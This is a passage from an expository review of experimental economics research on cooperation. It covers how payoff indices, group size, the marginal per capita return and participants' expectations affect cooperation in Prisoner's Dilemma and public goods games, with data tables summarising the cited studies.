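This removes much of the support for RISK as the main influence, but doesn't show that RISK has no effect. With only 36 games, the margin of error is wide enough to include Mengel's original estimate. TEMPT may also have an effect, since its estimate is large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The studies also differ in their instructions and procedures, which may affect cooperation as much as the payoffs do.

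### Eight games with independent payoffs

Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with 1,993 participants. In the first, 62 people each played 15 games covering a wide range of payoffs. Cooperation ranged from 37% to 77% across the games, and rose by about 4 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in EFF. RISK and TEMPT had no clear effect, but the three indices did not vary fully independently across these games.

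The main experiments used eight games. R was always 500, and the researchers set T, P and S to produce every combination of a high and a low value for each index. In Study 1, 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 MTurk workers played all eight games. They saw no results until the end, when the researchers paid them for one game chosen at random. In Study 2, 1,609 MTurk workers each played just one game, with about 200 people per game.

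| Game | T | P | S | RISK | TEMPT | EFF | Students, all eight games | MTurk, all eight games | MTurk, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 2 | 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 4 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
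| 5 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 7 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 8 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Averaging the four games with a high value of an index, and comparing them with the four that have a low value, gives the effect of each index in percentage points:

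| Change | Students, all eight games | MTurk, all eight games | MTurk, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK from 0.55 to 0.90 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| TEMPT from 0.17 to 0.38 | −9 | −11 | 0 |
| EFF from 0.20 to 0.60 | +10 | +5 | +8 |

Higher efficiency increased cooperation in all three groups. Higher temptation reduced it by about 10 points among people who played all eight games, but had no average effect among people who saw only one. Risk made little difference in any group. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people worry about losing to a defector only if they expect their partner to defect, and most people who expect that want to defect anyway. They therefore reverse Mengel's advice and recommend increasing the gains from mutual cooperation before trying to make cooperation safer.

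The indices in these games are independent only as proportions. Halving P without changing RISK also required halving S, which halved the amount of money a participant lost by cooperating with a defector. This smaller loss is probably not why participants cooperated more in the high-efficiency games, because changing S alone altered the same loss by 70 units in some pairs of games and 140 in others, and cooperation barely changed.

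The researchers raised efficiency by lowering the payoff from mutual defection, while mutual cooperation always paid 500. A larger multiplier k instead raises the payoff from mutual cooperation. The results of Charness and colleagues, who raised that payoff (R), suggest that people respond to this kind of change too, but temptation fell at the same time in their study.

The K-index doesn't depend on the show-up fee, so it allows a rough comparison with the transfer game. Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation increased with the K-index in every group. Going from k = 2 to k = 10 raises the K-index from 0.33 to 0.82. If the relationship in Study 2 held over that range, cooperation would rise by about 11 percentage points. The Study 1 estimates imply about 14 points for MTurk workers and 19 for students. Capraro and colleagues found that the average transfer rose by about 19% of the endowment.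 These results are reasonably close for such different games, but the eight games Gächter and colleagues tested have K-indices of only 0.13 to 0.59, so the calculation extends well beyond their data.

### Seeing one game or several

The effect of temptation differed too much between the two studies to attribute to chance. Among MTurk workers, raising TEMPT lowered cooperation by 11 points in Study 1, while the margin of error in Study 2 allows a fall of about 5 points at most. The games and instructions were almost the same, and both groups came from MTurk, although 24% of the workers in Study 1 dropped out before the end.

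Gächter and colleagues think that comparing games makes temptation more noticeable. A person who sees only game 3 learns that defecting on a cooperator pays 800 instead of 500, but has no other game to show whether that is unusually high or low. A person who has just played game 1, where the same choice paid 600, notices that defecting has become more profitable. Since temptation appeals to self-interest, noticing it may lead people to act more selfishly. Together with the suspicion that the experimenter expects a reaction, this would make people who see several games respond more strongly than people who see one.

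Cooperation also tended to decline from one round to the next, although nobody had yet learned what any partner had done. So a person's eighth decision isn't equivalent to a first decision in the same game.

The choice of design changed the researchers' conclusions. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020) concluded that temptation had the largest effect and that reducing it was the most important way to increase cooperation. The 2024 paper, which includes the study with one game per person, ranks efficiency as the most important factor.

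An experiment in which the same people see a multiplier of k = 2 and then k = 10 may therefore overstate how much k would matter to someone who saw only one of these values. Capraro and colleagues gave each person a single k, so their smaller estimate is a better guide to how people behave in isolated encounters. An experiment that shows people both values is more relevant to situations where they can compare opportunities to cooperate.

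The effect of higher efficiency in Study 2 also seemed to depend on T. Higher efficiency raised cooperation by 14 points in both pairs of games when T was 600, but when T was 800 it did so by only 3 points in one pair and not at all in the other. Each of these differences has a sampling error of about 5 points, so the pattern is only suggestive, but greater efficiency may do little when temptation is high. A larger multiplier would avoid this problem because it lowers TEMPT as it raises EFF.

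Study 1 also provides evidence on whether each person has a fixed threshold, which Capraro and colleagues could not determine. About two thirds of participants cooperated in some games and defected in others. Between 30% and 36% cooperated at least once in a low-efficiency game and defected in the matching game with higher efficiency. Strict thresholds therefore can't describe everyone. For some people, a change in payoffs seems to alter the probability of cooperating without determining what they will do.

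### Participants who barely respond

Even when people see several games, they don't always respond to the payoffs. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson, 2021) compared students in a laboratory with people recruited online through MTurk and Prolific. Everyone played two Prisoner's Dilemmas, with K-indices of 0.50 and 0.71. Based on the results of Charness and colleagues, the researchers expected cooperation to be about 17 percentage points higher in the second game. Among 385 people on Prolific, cooperation was 56.6% in the first game and 57.7% in the second.

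To check whether participants were paying attention, the researchers added two games in which cooperating earned a player more whatever the partner did, and also increased the pair's total. Someone who defected in either game had probably misunderstood it or not looked at it properly. About 12% of Prolific participants defected, close to the 11% among students, so inattention doesn't explain why Prolific participants responded so little. On MTurk, 37% defected, although all the participants there had passed a comprehension test. That figure rose by 16 percentage points when the table listed defection first.

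In a 2023 revision, Rigotti, Wilson and Gupta added students who took part over Zoom and a group of MTurk workers whom CloudResearch had screened for attention. The cooperation rate was 12.2 percentage points higher in the second game than in the first among both groups of students, and 7.4 points higher among the screened workers. Each student group had only 74 members, so 12.2 points is a net difference of nine people, but the agreement between the two groups is reassuring. The unscreened MTurk workers cooperated slightly less in the second game.

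The stakes also differed, since every student received the payoff from one game, while online participants had a one-in-ten chance of being paid for a game. The weaker response online could therefore reflect smaller expected earnings as well as differences between the people. The stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the screened workers had the same one-in-ten chance as the people on Prolific and still responded.

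The researchers recruited another 125 people and added two games with a much lower K-index to test whether Prolific participants would respond to a larger change. The table shows all four games in order of K-index.

| T | R | P | S | K-index | TEMPT | EFF | RISK | First Prolific sample | Second Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $14 | $13 | $5 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.62 | – | 32% |
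| $27 | $18 | $12 | $3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | – | 33% |
| $28 | $21 | $8 | $2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 57% | 49% |
| $22 | $19 | $9 | $8 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 58% | 58% |

This time people did respond to the payoffs, and cooperation was 26 points higher in the game with the highest K-index than in the one with the lowest. That is a little over half of the 48 points the researchers expected from laboratory results. The screened MTurk workers showed the same difference in a similar follow-up.

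The indices in the table suggest another reason for the near-zero response in the first sample. Between the two original games, the K-index rises because temptation and risk fall, but efficiency also falls slightly, and the gain from mutual cooperation drops from $13 to $10. If people respond mainly to efficiency, as Study 2 by Gächter and colleagues suggests, there was little reason to expect more cooperation in the second game. The students' response would then reflect the lower temptation, which matters to people who see several games. Raising the multiplier in a transfer game always increases efficiency, so the Prolific result is weak evidence that online participants would ignore a higher multiplier.

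Poor attention on MTurk is a more general concern, because Capraro and colleagues and Gächter and colleagues both recruited there. People who choose without looking at the payoffs push cooperation towards 50% in every game, which makes real differences between games look smaller. In Study 2, most participants expected their partner to choose whichever option was randomly labelled "A", regardless of the payoffs. Efficiency affected cooperation despite this noise, so its effect among attentive people may be larger than the 8 points in the table.

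## Public goods experiments that vary the return and the group size

In the public goods game, a higher marginal per capita return (m) means that a contribution benefits the others more and costs the giver less. Most experiments run for about ten rounds, and after each round participants see how much their group gave. Contributions therefore depend on what people have seen others do as well as on the payoffs.

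### Separating the return from the group size

Economists long expected people in larger groups to contribute less. This could be because more people share the same pool, so m falls, or because being one of many discourages giving even if m stays the same. Isaac, Walker and Thomas (1984), in *Divergent evidence on free riding*, and Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the two effects by testing groups of 4 and 10 at both m = 0.3 and m = 0.75. The table shows the average share of the endowment that people contributed, using figures compiled by Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) in *Cooperation in Small Groups*. The experienced participants had played the game before.

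| Group size | m | Pool multiplier r | B | 1984, new participants | 1984, experienced participants | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 27% | 12% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.9 | 33% | 34% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 27 | 65% | 54% | 46% |

If an experimenter always triples the pool, enlarging the group from 4 to 10 lowers the return, m, from 0.75 to 0.3. Contributions also fall in all three data sets, for example from 50% to 29% in the 1988 data. When m is held at 0.3, larger groups give more, and at 0.75 group size makes little difference. The fall in contributions in these data is therefore due to the lower return rather than to group size itself. *Divergent evidence on free riding* described the effect of group size at a constant return as ambiguous, with some evidence of a reversal.

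Raising m from 0.3 to 0.75 increased contributions by 37 or 38 percentage points in groups of four, and by 17 to 32 points in groups of ten. These effects are large but come from few groups. The 1988 data included nine groups of four at m = 0.3 and only three groups for each other combination of m and group size. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) compares those data with its own results. Isaac and Walker found no statistical support for an effect of group size alone. Nosenzo and colleagues retested the averages and concluded that the rise from 13% to 29% was unlikely to be chance.

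Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, looked for patterns across 27 studies with 711 groups. Contributions were higher when m was higher, when participants could communicate, when the same people stayed together, when the instructions presented contributing in a positive light, and when the participants were children. They were lower when endowments were unequal, when participants had experience of the game, and when the experimenter asked them beforehand what they expected others to do. Nosenzo and colleagues note that the effect of group size in Zelmer's analysis was positive but significant only at the 10% level.

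### Where in its range the return matters

Most of these experiments compared two or three returns, too few to show where in its range m matters most. Van den Berg, Dewitte and colleagues (2020) tested twelve returns in *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods game*. They recruited 648 people on MTurk, put them in groups of three, and multiplied the pool by a factor between 1.1 and 2.5, so that m ran from 0.367 to 0.833. Each person faced only one return, with 54 people assigned to each. Participants took a comprehension quiz and played two practice rounds, then played ten rounds with an endowment of 5 points in each.

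The researchers regrouped people every round, so nobody could build up goodwill within a lasting group. But people played in batches of 18, and each would have needed 20 different partners to avoid repeats over ten rounds in groups of three, so some must have met more than once.

Contributions rose steeply at low returns and then levelled off at about 63% of the endowment. The table shows the slope of the curve that van den Berg and colleagues fitted to all ten rounds. The increases are relative, so a 10% increase would raise a contribution of 0.30 to 0.33.

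| m | B in a group of three | Increase in the average contribution for each 0.02 added to m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 to 0.55 | 1.1 to 2.4 | 4% to 12% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 2.4 to 4.7 | 1% to 4% |
| Above 0.70 | Above 4.7 | Less than 1% |

About 80% of the total change in contributions occurred below m = 0.58. The benefit-to-cost ratio, B, more than doubles between m = 0.70 and m = 0.833, but contributions hardly changed over that range.

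A levelling-off like this makes sense if people differ in how much they care about others. As in the transfer game, giving is worthwhile only to people who value others' money at more than 1/B of their own. That threshold is 0.86 at the lowest return, 0.41 at m = 0.55, 0.21 at m = 0.70 and 0.10 at the highest return, m = 0.833. Only people whose concern for others lies between 0.10 and 0.21 would start giving when m rises from 0.70 to 0.833, and there may be few of them. People who don't care about others' earnings keep their money at every return, which would hold the average below 100%.

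The flat part of the curve is less certain than the steep part. Only two of the twelve returns were above 0.70, so the flat part is based on 108 people and a fitted curve with little flexibility. But Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe found a similar shape in a laboratory experiment with groups of four. Raising m from 0.3 to 0.5 had a strong effect, and raising it further to 0.75 added little, according to *An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2014). The return at which contributions level off may also depend on who takes part. MTurk participants tend to contribute more than people in laboratories, and van den Berg and colleagues suggest that laboratory contributions might keep rising up to a higher return.

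### How contributions change over ten rounds

Contributions fell over the ten rounds, and they fell most where the return was lowest. The average dropped from 38% of the endowment to 17% at m = 0.367, but only from 68% to 61% at m = 0.833. The gap between the two returns grew from 30 percentage points in the first round to 44 in the last, so about a third of the final gap developed after the first round. An average over all ten rounds will therefore overstate how much the return matters to someone deciding for the first time. The first-round curve had the same shape as the overall curve but was less pronounced.

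Participants saw everyone's contributions after each round, which seems to explain part of the decline. Weimann and colleagues ran ten-round games in much larger groups and found that contributions declined less when participants got no information about what others had contributed.

The decline in contributions also depends on how many rounds remain, so learning that free riding pays cannot fully explain it. Isaac, Walker and Williams had groups of ten play for 40 or 60 rounds at m = 0.3. In the two 40-round groups, contributions started at 57.5% and fell to 6.8% by the end. In the 60-round group they fell from 51% to 19%, and at round 40 they were still higher than in the shorter games. The people in the 60-round group had already taken part in three such experiments, yet they began by contributing about half their tokens. With only three groups the comparison is rough, but players this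 experienced are unlikely to have needed another 60 rounds to learn that keeping a token pays more.

The decline in contributions over repeated rounds isn't universal. In *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993) randomly assigned participants different values for the public good relative to private money, and changed these assignments after every round. They saw much more free riding than earlier researchers had, and very little decline.

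### Groups of up to 100

Isaac, Walker and Williams wanted to know whether ten people were too few to behave like a large group. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Paying so many people was expensive, so most earned extra credit towards a course grade instead, and each round lasted several days. The next table lists the average contributions for the eight main combinations, in order of B.

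| Group size | m | B | m − 1/n | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.05 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 0.20 | 26% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 40 | 0.3 | 17 | 0.28 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 27 | 0.65 | 44% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 42 | 0.29 | 40% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 117 | 0.73 | 39% |
| 100 | 0.75 | 297 | 0.74 | 38% |

When the return m was 0.3, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed far more than the small groups. At m = 0.75, group size made no clear difference. People in the large groups gave about as much at 0.3 as at 0.75.

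This may be because contributions in the table rise until B reaches about 9 and then stay roughly level. In a group of 40, even the low return gives a B of 17, which is already past that point.

The researchers arrived at a similar idea by asking how much the other members would have to give, on average, for someone who gives one token to break even. The giver loses 1 − m and needs the others to contribute (1 − m)/m in total, or (1 − m)/((n − 1)m) each, which is exactly 1/B. At m = 0.3, this amount is 0.78 of a token in a group of four but only 0.06 in a group of 40. The researchers raised it to 0.83 in groups of 40 by lowering the return to 0.03. Contributions then fell steeply over the rounds, as they had in groups of four at m = 0.3. So the return does affect contributions in large groups, but at much lower values.

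The contribution levels are hard to interpret because the computer recorded a zero whenever a student failed to log on for a round. In the groups of 100, between 35% and 45% of members missed each of the last five rounds, while contributions averaged 30% to 40% of tokens, so those who made a choice must have given roughly half their tokens or more. In groups of four, students missed more rounds when the return was low, which exaggerates the effect of the return there if some of them merely forgot. The researchers also ran three ordinary one-session experiments for cash, with groups of 40 at m = 0.3. Contributions were even higher than in the extra-credit version, so the missed rounds did not cause the surprisingly high contributions in large groups.

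### Groups of two to eight

If group size alone makes cooperation harder, cooperation might fall before a group reaches four people. Nosenzo and colleagues therefore included pairs and groups of three in their experiment with 364 students at the University of Nottingham. Each group kept the same members for ten rounds.

| Group size | m | B | First round | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
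| 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 40% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 3 | 52% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3 | 77% | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 71% | 55% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 9 | 74% | 65% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.75 | 21 | 77% | 49% | 19% |

The low return gave the familiar result that larger groups contribute more, with groups of eight contributing about twice as much as groups of four. At the high return, larger groups contributed less. Groups of every size started at about the same level, but pairs stayed near that level until the last round, while contributions in groups of eight fell. The average for groups of three does not fit the trend, though it does not differ reliably from the average for groups of four.

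Nosenzo and colleagues mention a possible reason, the "bad apple" hypothesis. Many people cooperate only as long as others do, so a single free rider can start a decline, and larger groups are more likely to include one. If one person in five never contributes, 36% of pairs and 83% of groups of eight will include at least one such person. People in small groups may also think that their own free riding will influence what the others do next. In pairs they are probably right, since the other player has nobody else to respond to. Both explanations apply to groups that stay together, so they explain little about behavior in a single encounter.

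At the low return, contributions collapsed in both sizes of group, so a free rider had less cooperation to undermine. The extra benefit to others in a larger group could then have a visible effect on contributions.

B is 3 in both the second and third rows of the table, yet people gave 52% in the first round in groups of eight and 77% in pairs. In the group of eight, contributing a unit costs 0.70 and gives the others 2.10 between them. In the pair, it costs 0.25 and gives the partner 0.75. The pairs gave more even though r was only 1.5, compared with 2.4 in the groups of eight. A smaller personal loss seems to encourage giving even when B is the same. Pairs also have more reason to build goodwill, so the smaller loss may not explain the whole difference.

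### The distance between the return and its lower limit

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are bad at providing things that benefit all their members, because one person's contribution makes little noticeable difference to the others. A group of 40 with m = 0.3 is a poor test of this claim because each contributed dollar gives every member 30 cents, a noticeable amount.

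In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) tested returns as low as 0.02 in groups of 60 and 100. No single laboratory had enough seats, so they connected four in Germany over the internet, and participants could see the other rooms in a silent video conference. Everyone received €1.20 in each of ten rounds and stayed in the same group. A total of 5,160 people took part, including those in later experiments with other group sizes and returns. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, a 2018 version of the same paper, lists the results for all thirteen combinations of group size and return that used the connected laboratories. The table orders them by m − 1/n, the difference between the return, m, and its lower limit, 1/n.

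| Group size | m | B | m − 1/n | First round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.003 | 26% | 11% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.007 | 26% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | 0.010 | 25% | 12% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 0.010 | 32% | 13% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 1.6 | 0.015 | 35% | 16% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.023 | 36% | 20% |
| 30 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 0.027 | 40% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.1 | 0.030 | 39% | 23% |
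| 40 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.035 | 36% | 19% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 3.8 | 0.043 | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.12 | 4.0 | 0.087 | 37% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.12 | 5.3 | 0.095 | 42% | 31% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.125 | 42% | 27% |

Over the ten rounds, groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 gave 23% of their money, which was not reliably less than the 27% given by groups of eight with a return of 0.25. Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson's prediction fails. It certainly failed in the first round, when the groups of 60 and 100 gave between a quarter and two fifths of their money at returns of 0.02 and 0.04. By the tenth round these groups gave only 3% to 8%, which is closer to what Olson expected, though contributions had also fallen to 13% in the groups of eight.

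Raising the return from 0.02 to 0.04 nearly doubled average contributions in groups of 60, from 11% to 20%. The net cost of contributing a euro fell only from 98 cents to 96 cents, while the total gain to the other 59 members rose from €1.18 to €2.36. The two-cent saving can hardly explain the increase in contributions.

Weimann and colleagues use the distance m − 1/n as a rough measure of how noticeable the benefit of cooperating is. They argue that people also need to be confident the others have noticed it, and they expect each increase in the distance to matter less than the one before. As a test, they compared groups of 100 at m = 0.02 with groups of 20 at m = 0.06. The distance is 0.01 in both, and average contributions were close, at 13% and 12%. First-round contributions were less similar, at 32% and 25%.

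Several other measures track the results nearly as well. One is the smallest share of the group that must contribute for the contributors to do as well as if nobody had, which equals 1/r. In a group of 60 with m = 0.04, that is 25 people, or 42% of the group. When Weimann and colleagues fitted average contributions with a straight line, this share fitted slightly better than the distance. The distance fitted better once they allowed the line to curve, and this curved version was the best fit in nine of their twelve analyses.

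B also predicts average contributions fairly well. The three combinations with a B of 1.2 have the three lowest averages, even though their group sizes range from 20 to 60. Across all thirteen combinations, the rank correlation with average contributions is 0.94 for the distance and 0.85 for B. B predicts worst for the groups of eight, which gave more than expected from their B of 2.3, and for the groups of 100 at m = 0.02, which gave less. Giving cost the giver least in the former and most in the latter, so the advantage of the distance over B may come from the cost of giving rather than from what people notice.

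There is also no fixed distance at which contributions stop rising. In the table, first-round contributions stay around 40% once the distance reaches about 0.03. But van den Berg and colleagues saw them rise from 38% to 68% as the distance increased from 0.03 to 0.50, and the groups that Nosenzo and colleagues tested at m = 0.75 began at over 70%. The distance is a useful summary of one set of experiments and reflects how the same m can be generous in a large group and barely worthwhile in a small one, but it doesn't predict how much people will give in a new setting.

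### Larger groups with a fixed benefit

In all these experiments with a constant m, each contribution creates more total benefit in a larger group. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (Barcelo and Capraro, 2015) compared this arrangement with one in which the total benefit stays the same regardless of group size. The participants, recruited on MTurk, each made only one decision and had to answer comprehension questions correctly.

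In the public goods game, each person had $0.10 and m was 0.5. The 66 people in groups of 40 contributed more than the 62 in groups of four, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. In the other game, an n-person Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating cost $0.10 and produced $0.30, which the other players shared equally. The 78 people in groups of eleven cooperated less than the 75 in pairs, but this difference was only just significant, so the evidence for it is weaker.

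In the public goods game, B rises from 3 in a group of four to 39 in a group of 40, but in the n-person Prisoner's Dilemma it is 3 at both group sizes. Each cooperator there provides $0.30 in total, which goes to one person in a pair and is split among ten people, at 3 cents each, in a group of eleven. A player who thinks half of the others will cooperate expects to receive $0.15 from them, whatever the size of the group. The lower cooperation in the larger groups must therefore come from something other than B or the money a player expects from the others.

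Barcelo and Capraro suggest that people imagine what would happen if everyone acted as a team, and then consider the risk that someone defects. This risk is higher in a larger group because more people could defect. In the public goods game, the reward for full cooperation also grows with group size, and this outweighs the added risk. The mathematical version of their idea correctly predicts the direction of both effects, but its predictions for the amounts are far off.

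Many real public goods fall between these two games, because extra contributions eventually stop helping. A hospital that needs 50 litres of blood gains nothing from a 51st. In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) studied a game in which the return rises with the number of cooperators up to a critical mass of 10 or 20 and then stays constant. Cooperation increased with group size, whereas earlier work by Capraro and Barcelo had suggested that it would peak in groups of medium size. The critical mass made no difference. About half of the participants defected every time, and somewhat under a tenth always cooperated.

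Unusually, the same people played in groups of every size, but in a fixed order, starting with 40 and ending with 5, over eight sessions two weeks apart. Cooperation often declines when people decide repeatedly, even if they learn nothing about the others' choices, as Gächter and colleagues found in their Prisoner's Dilemmas. Here, such a decline would look like an effect of group size. The researchers checked that people who dropped out had not cooperated at a different rate, but this doesn't separate the effect of size from that of order.

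### Thresholds and the step return

Some public goods, such as a bridge or a group order with a minimum size, are worth nothing until contributions reach a certain total. One contributed unit can produce nothing or the entire benefit, so the multiplier m has no fixed value. Researchers instead use the step return, which is the total value of the good to the group divided by the contributions needed to provide it.

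Suppose four players have 10 each, and each receives an extra 10 if the group contributes at least 20. The step return is the group's total reward divided by the threshold, which is 40/20 = 2. If the reward rises to 15 each, the step return is 3. People give more in threshold games when the step return is higher, just as they give more when the multiplier m is higher.

The reasons need not be the same, because keeping everything is no longer dominant. If the other three players have given 15 between them, a selfish player does best by giving the missing 5 and receiving 10. If they have given nothing, the same player cannot reach the threshold alone and keeps the money. A higher step return increases the amount a selfish player would pay to close the gap. So people who give more when the step return is higher may be trying to increase their own earnings.

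## Single decisions and the part played by expectations

A higher return raises contributions when people play several rounds, but researchers disagree about whether it does so when each person decides only once. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, doubled the return and saw no clear change in contributions. Gächter and Marino Fages also doubled it, and contributions rose by about a tenth of the endowment. Both teams found that people's contributions closely followed what they expected others to give, so much of the dispute is about whether a higher return changes those expectations.

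### Doubling the return in a single decision

Struwe and colleagues ran two preregistered studies (they published their plans before collecting the data) with 2,232 people in total. Study 1 is the experiment from their 2023 working paper, with 952 people in groups of four. Some participants had 100 units and a return of m = 0.4, some had 100 units and m = 0.8, and the rest had 50 units and m = 0.8. Each person saw one version and made one contribution.

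With 100 units each, full cooperation gains each person £4.40 at the higher return, compared with £1.20 at m = 0.4. Halving the endowment at the higher return reduces that gain to £2.20 and keeps each person's earnings under full cooperation the same as at m = 0.4.

The main samples were 232 people from the British general population on Prolific, 240 University of Innsbruck students who took part online, and 244 who took part in the laboratory there. Everyone had to enter the correct return before continuing. Participants then guessed the average contribution of the other three members, earning up to £1.50 (or €1.50) for accuracy, and made their own contribution. The table compares both versions at m = 0.8 with the version at m = 0.4, in percentage points of the endowment.

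| Version at m = 0.8 | Change in contributions | 95% confidence interval | Change in expectations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment of 100 | −0.7 | −6.4 to 5.0 | −1.2 | −5.7 to 3.2 |
| Endowment of 50 | +4.7 | −0.9 to 10.3 | +1.6 | −2.8 to 6.0 |

Average contributions were between about 40% and 50% in all three samples, whichever version people saw. Expectations were between 39% and 49%, so people predicted each other's contributions well. Another 236 people on Prolific contributed first and guessed afterwards, and the order made no systematic difference.

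Struwe and colleagues conclude that they can exclude effects of about 8 points. However, that figure is the smallest true effect that a sample of this size would detect four times out of five, not the largest effect compatible with the results. The interval for equal endowments rules out an increase of more than about 5 points, while the interval for the halved endowment allows an increase of up to 10. Both intervals exclude the first-round differences of 17 to 30 points that earlier experiments found for changes of similar size.

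Contributions were widely spread, and the spread was similar at both returns, so the flat average is probably not due to people who always give nothing, half or everything regardless of the return. Misunderstanding is also an unlikely cause, since only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results. People who said they wanted to increase everyone's earnings gave about 24 points more than people who didn't, but this motive was no more common or influential at the higher return.

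Study 2, which the researchers ran first, used groups of eight in which four members could contribute and the other four only benefited. In one pair of versions the beneficiaries were passive, and in another they could send cash to the contributors. Doubling the return changed contributions by +1.6 points in the first pair and −2.8 in the second, with intervals extending about 9 points on either side of each estimate. In a fifth version, the beneficiaries could pay to raise the return. In 62 of 80 groups they paid enough to bring it to 0.8, and contributors in those groups gave only 2.5 points more than in the others. This comparison isn't randomised, because the groups set their own return.

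These eight-person groups were a less demanding test than they seem, because the benefit-to-cost ratio, B, was already 4.7 at the lower return. In the repeated experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, contributions hardly rose when B went above that level. Study 1 started from a B of 2, so its result is harder to explain.

### The contribution table

Many people contribute more when they expect others to contribute more. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, devised a direct way to measure this. They gave 44 students in Zurich 20 tokens each, in groups of four with m = 0.4. Each student first chose an ordinary, "unconditional" contribution, then filled in a contribution table stating how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20 tokens.

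To make both decisions count, a die throw selected one member of each group. The other three members contributed their unconditional amounts, and the selected member contributed the amount their table listed for the average of those three. Anyone could be selected, so everyone had a reason to fill in the table truthfully.

Suppose Maria enters the following amounts, with the rows in between filled in at the same rate.

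| If the others give on average | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria gives | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

If the die selects Maria and the others have given 8, 10 and 12 tokens, their average is 10 and Maria gives 6. The pool holds 36 tokens and returns 14.4 to each member, so Maria finishes with 28.4. If she had entered 0 in that row, she would have finished with 32. Each token she gives lowers her earnings by 0.6, whatever the others give, so a selfish person who understands the game enters 0 in every row.

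Thirteen of the 44 students did so. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average, and four of these matched it exactly. Six students had "hump-shaped" tables, in which entries rose until the others gave about half their tokens and then fell. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. Most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, and only about 12% of their entries were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a "self-serving bias".

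In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) tested whether people match others' contributions out of habit, without thinking about the payoffs. They used four games, one of which was the standard game. In another, a person earned most by giving 7 of their 20 tokens, whatever the others did, and giving less than 7 left the whole group worse off. Someone matching out of habit would still give 3 when the others gave 3. Most people who matched one-for-one in the standard game stopped matching where it would have hurt everyone, so they were evidently responding to the payoffs. The return from the pool was 0.4 in all four games, so this experiment doesn't show how the tables change with m.

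### Predicting a contribution from a belief

The table shows what a person would give for each possible average contribution by the others, but in an ordinary game the person has to decide without knowing that average. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) therefore also measured what each person believed the others would give. They then predicted the person's contribution by looking up that belief in the person's table. If Maria believes the others will give 10 tokens on average, the prediction is that she will give 6.

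A higher return could therefore increase Maria's contribution in two ways. She might fill in her table differently, for example entering 8 instead of 6 in the row for 10. Or she might keep the same table but expect the others to give 15, and in that row she gives 9. If neither her table nor her belief changes, the method predicts that she will give 6 at both returns.

Fischbacher and Gächter tested the predictions on 140 students who played ten rounds, with new groups each time and m = 0.4. The table alone predicted too little. Leaving out the tenth of participants with unclassifiable tables, a person's actual contribution was roughly

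0.44 × the table's prediction + 0.55 × the belief − 0.3.

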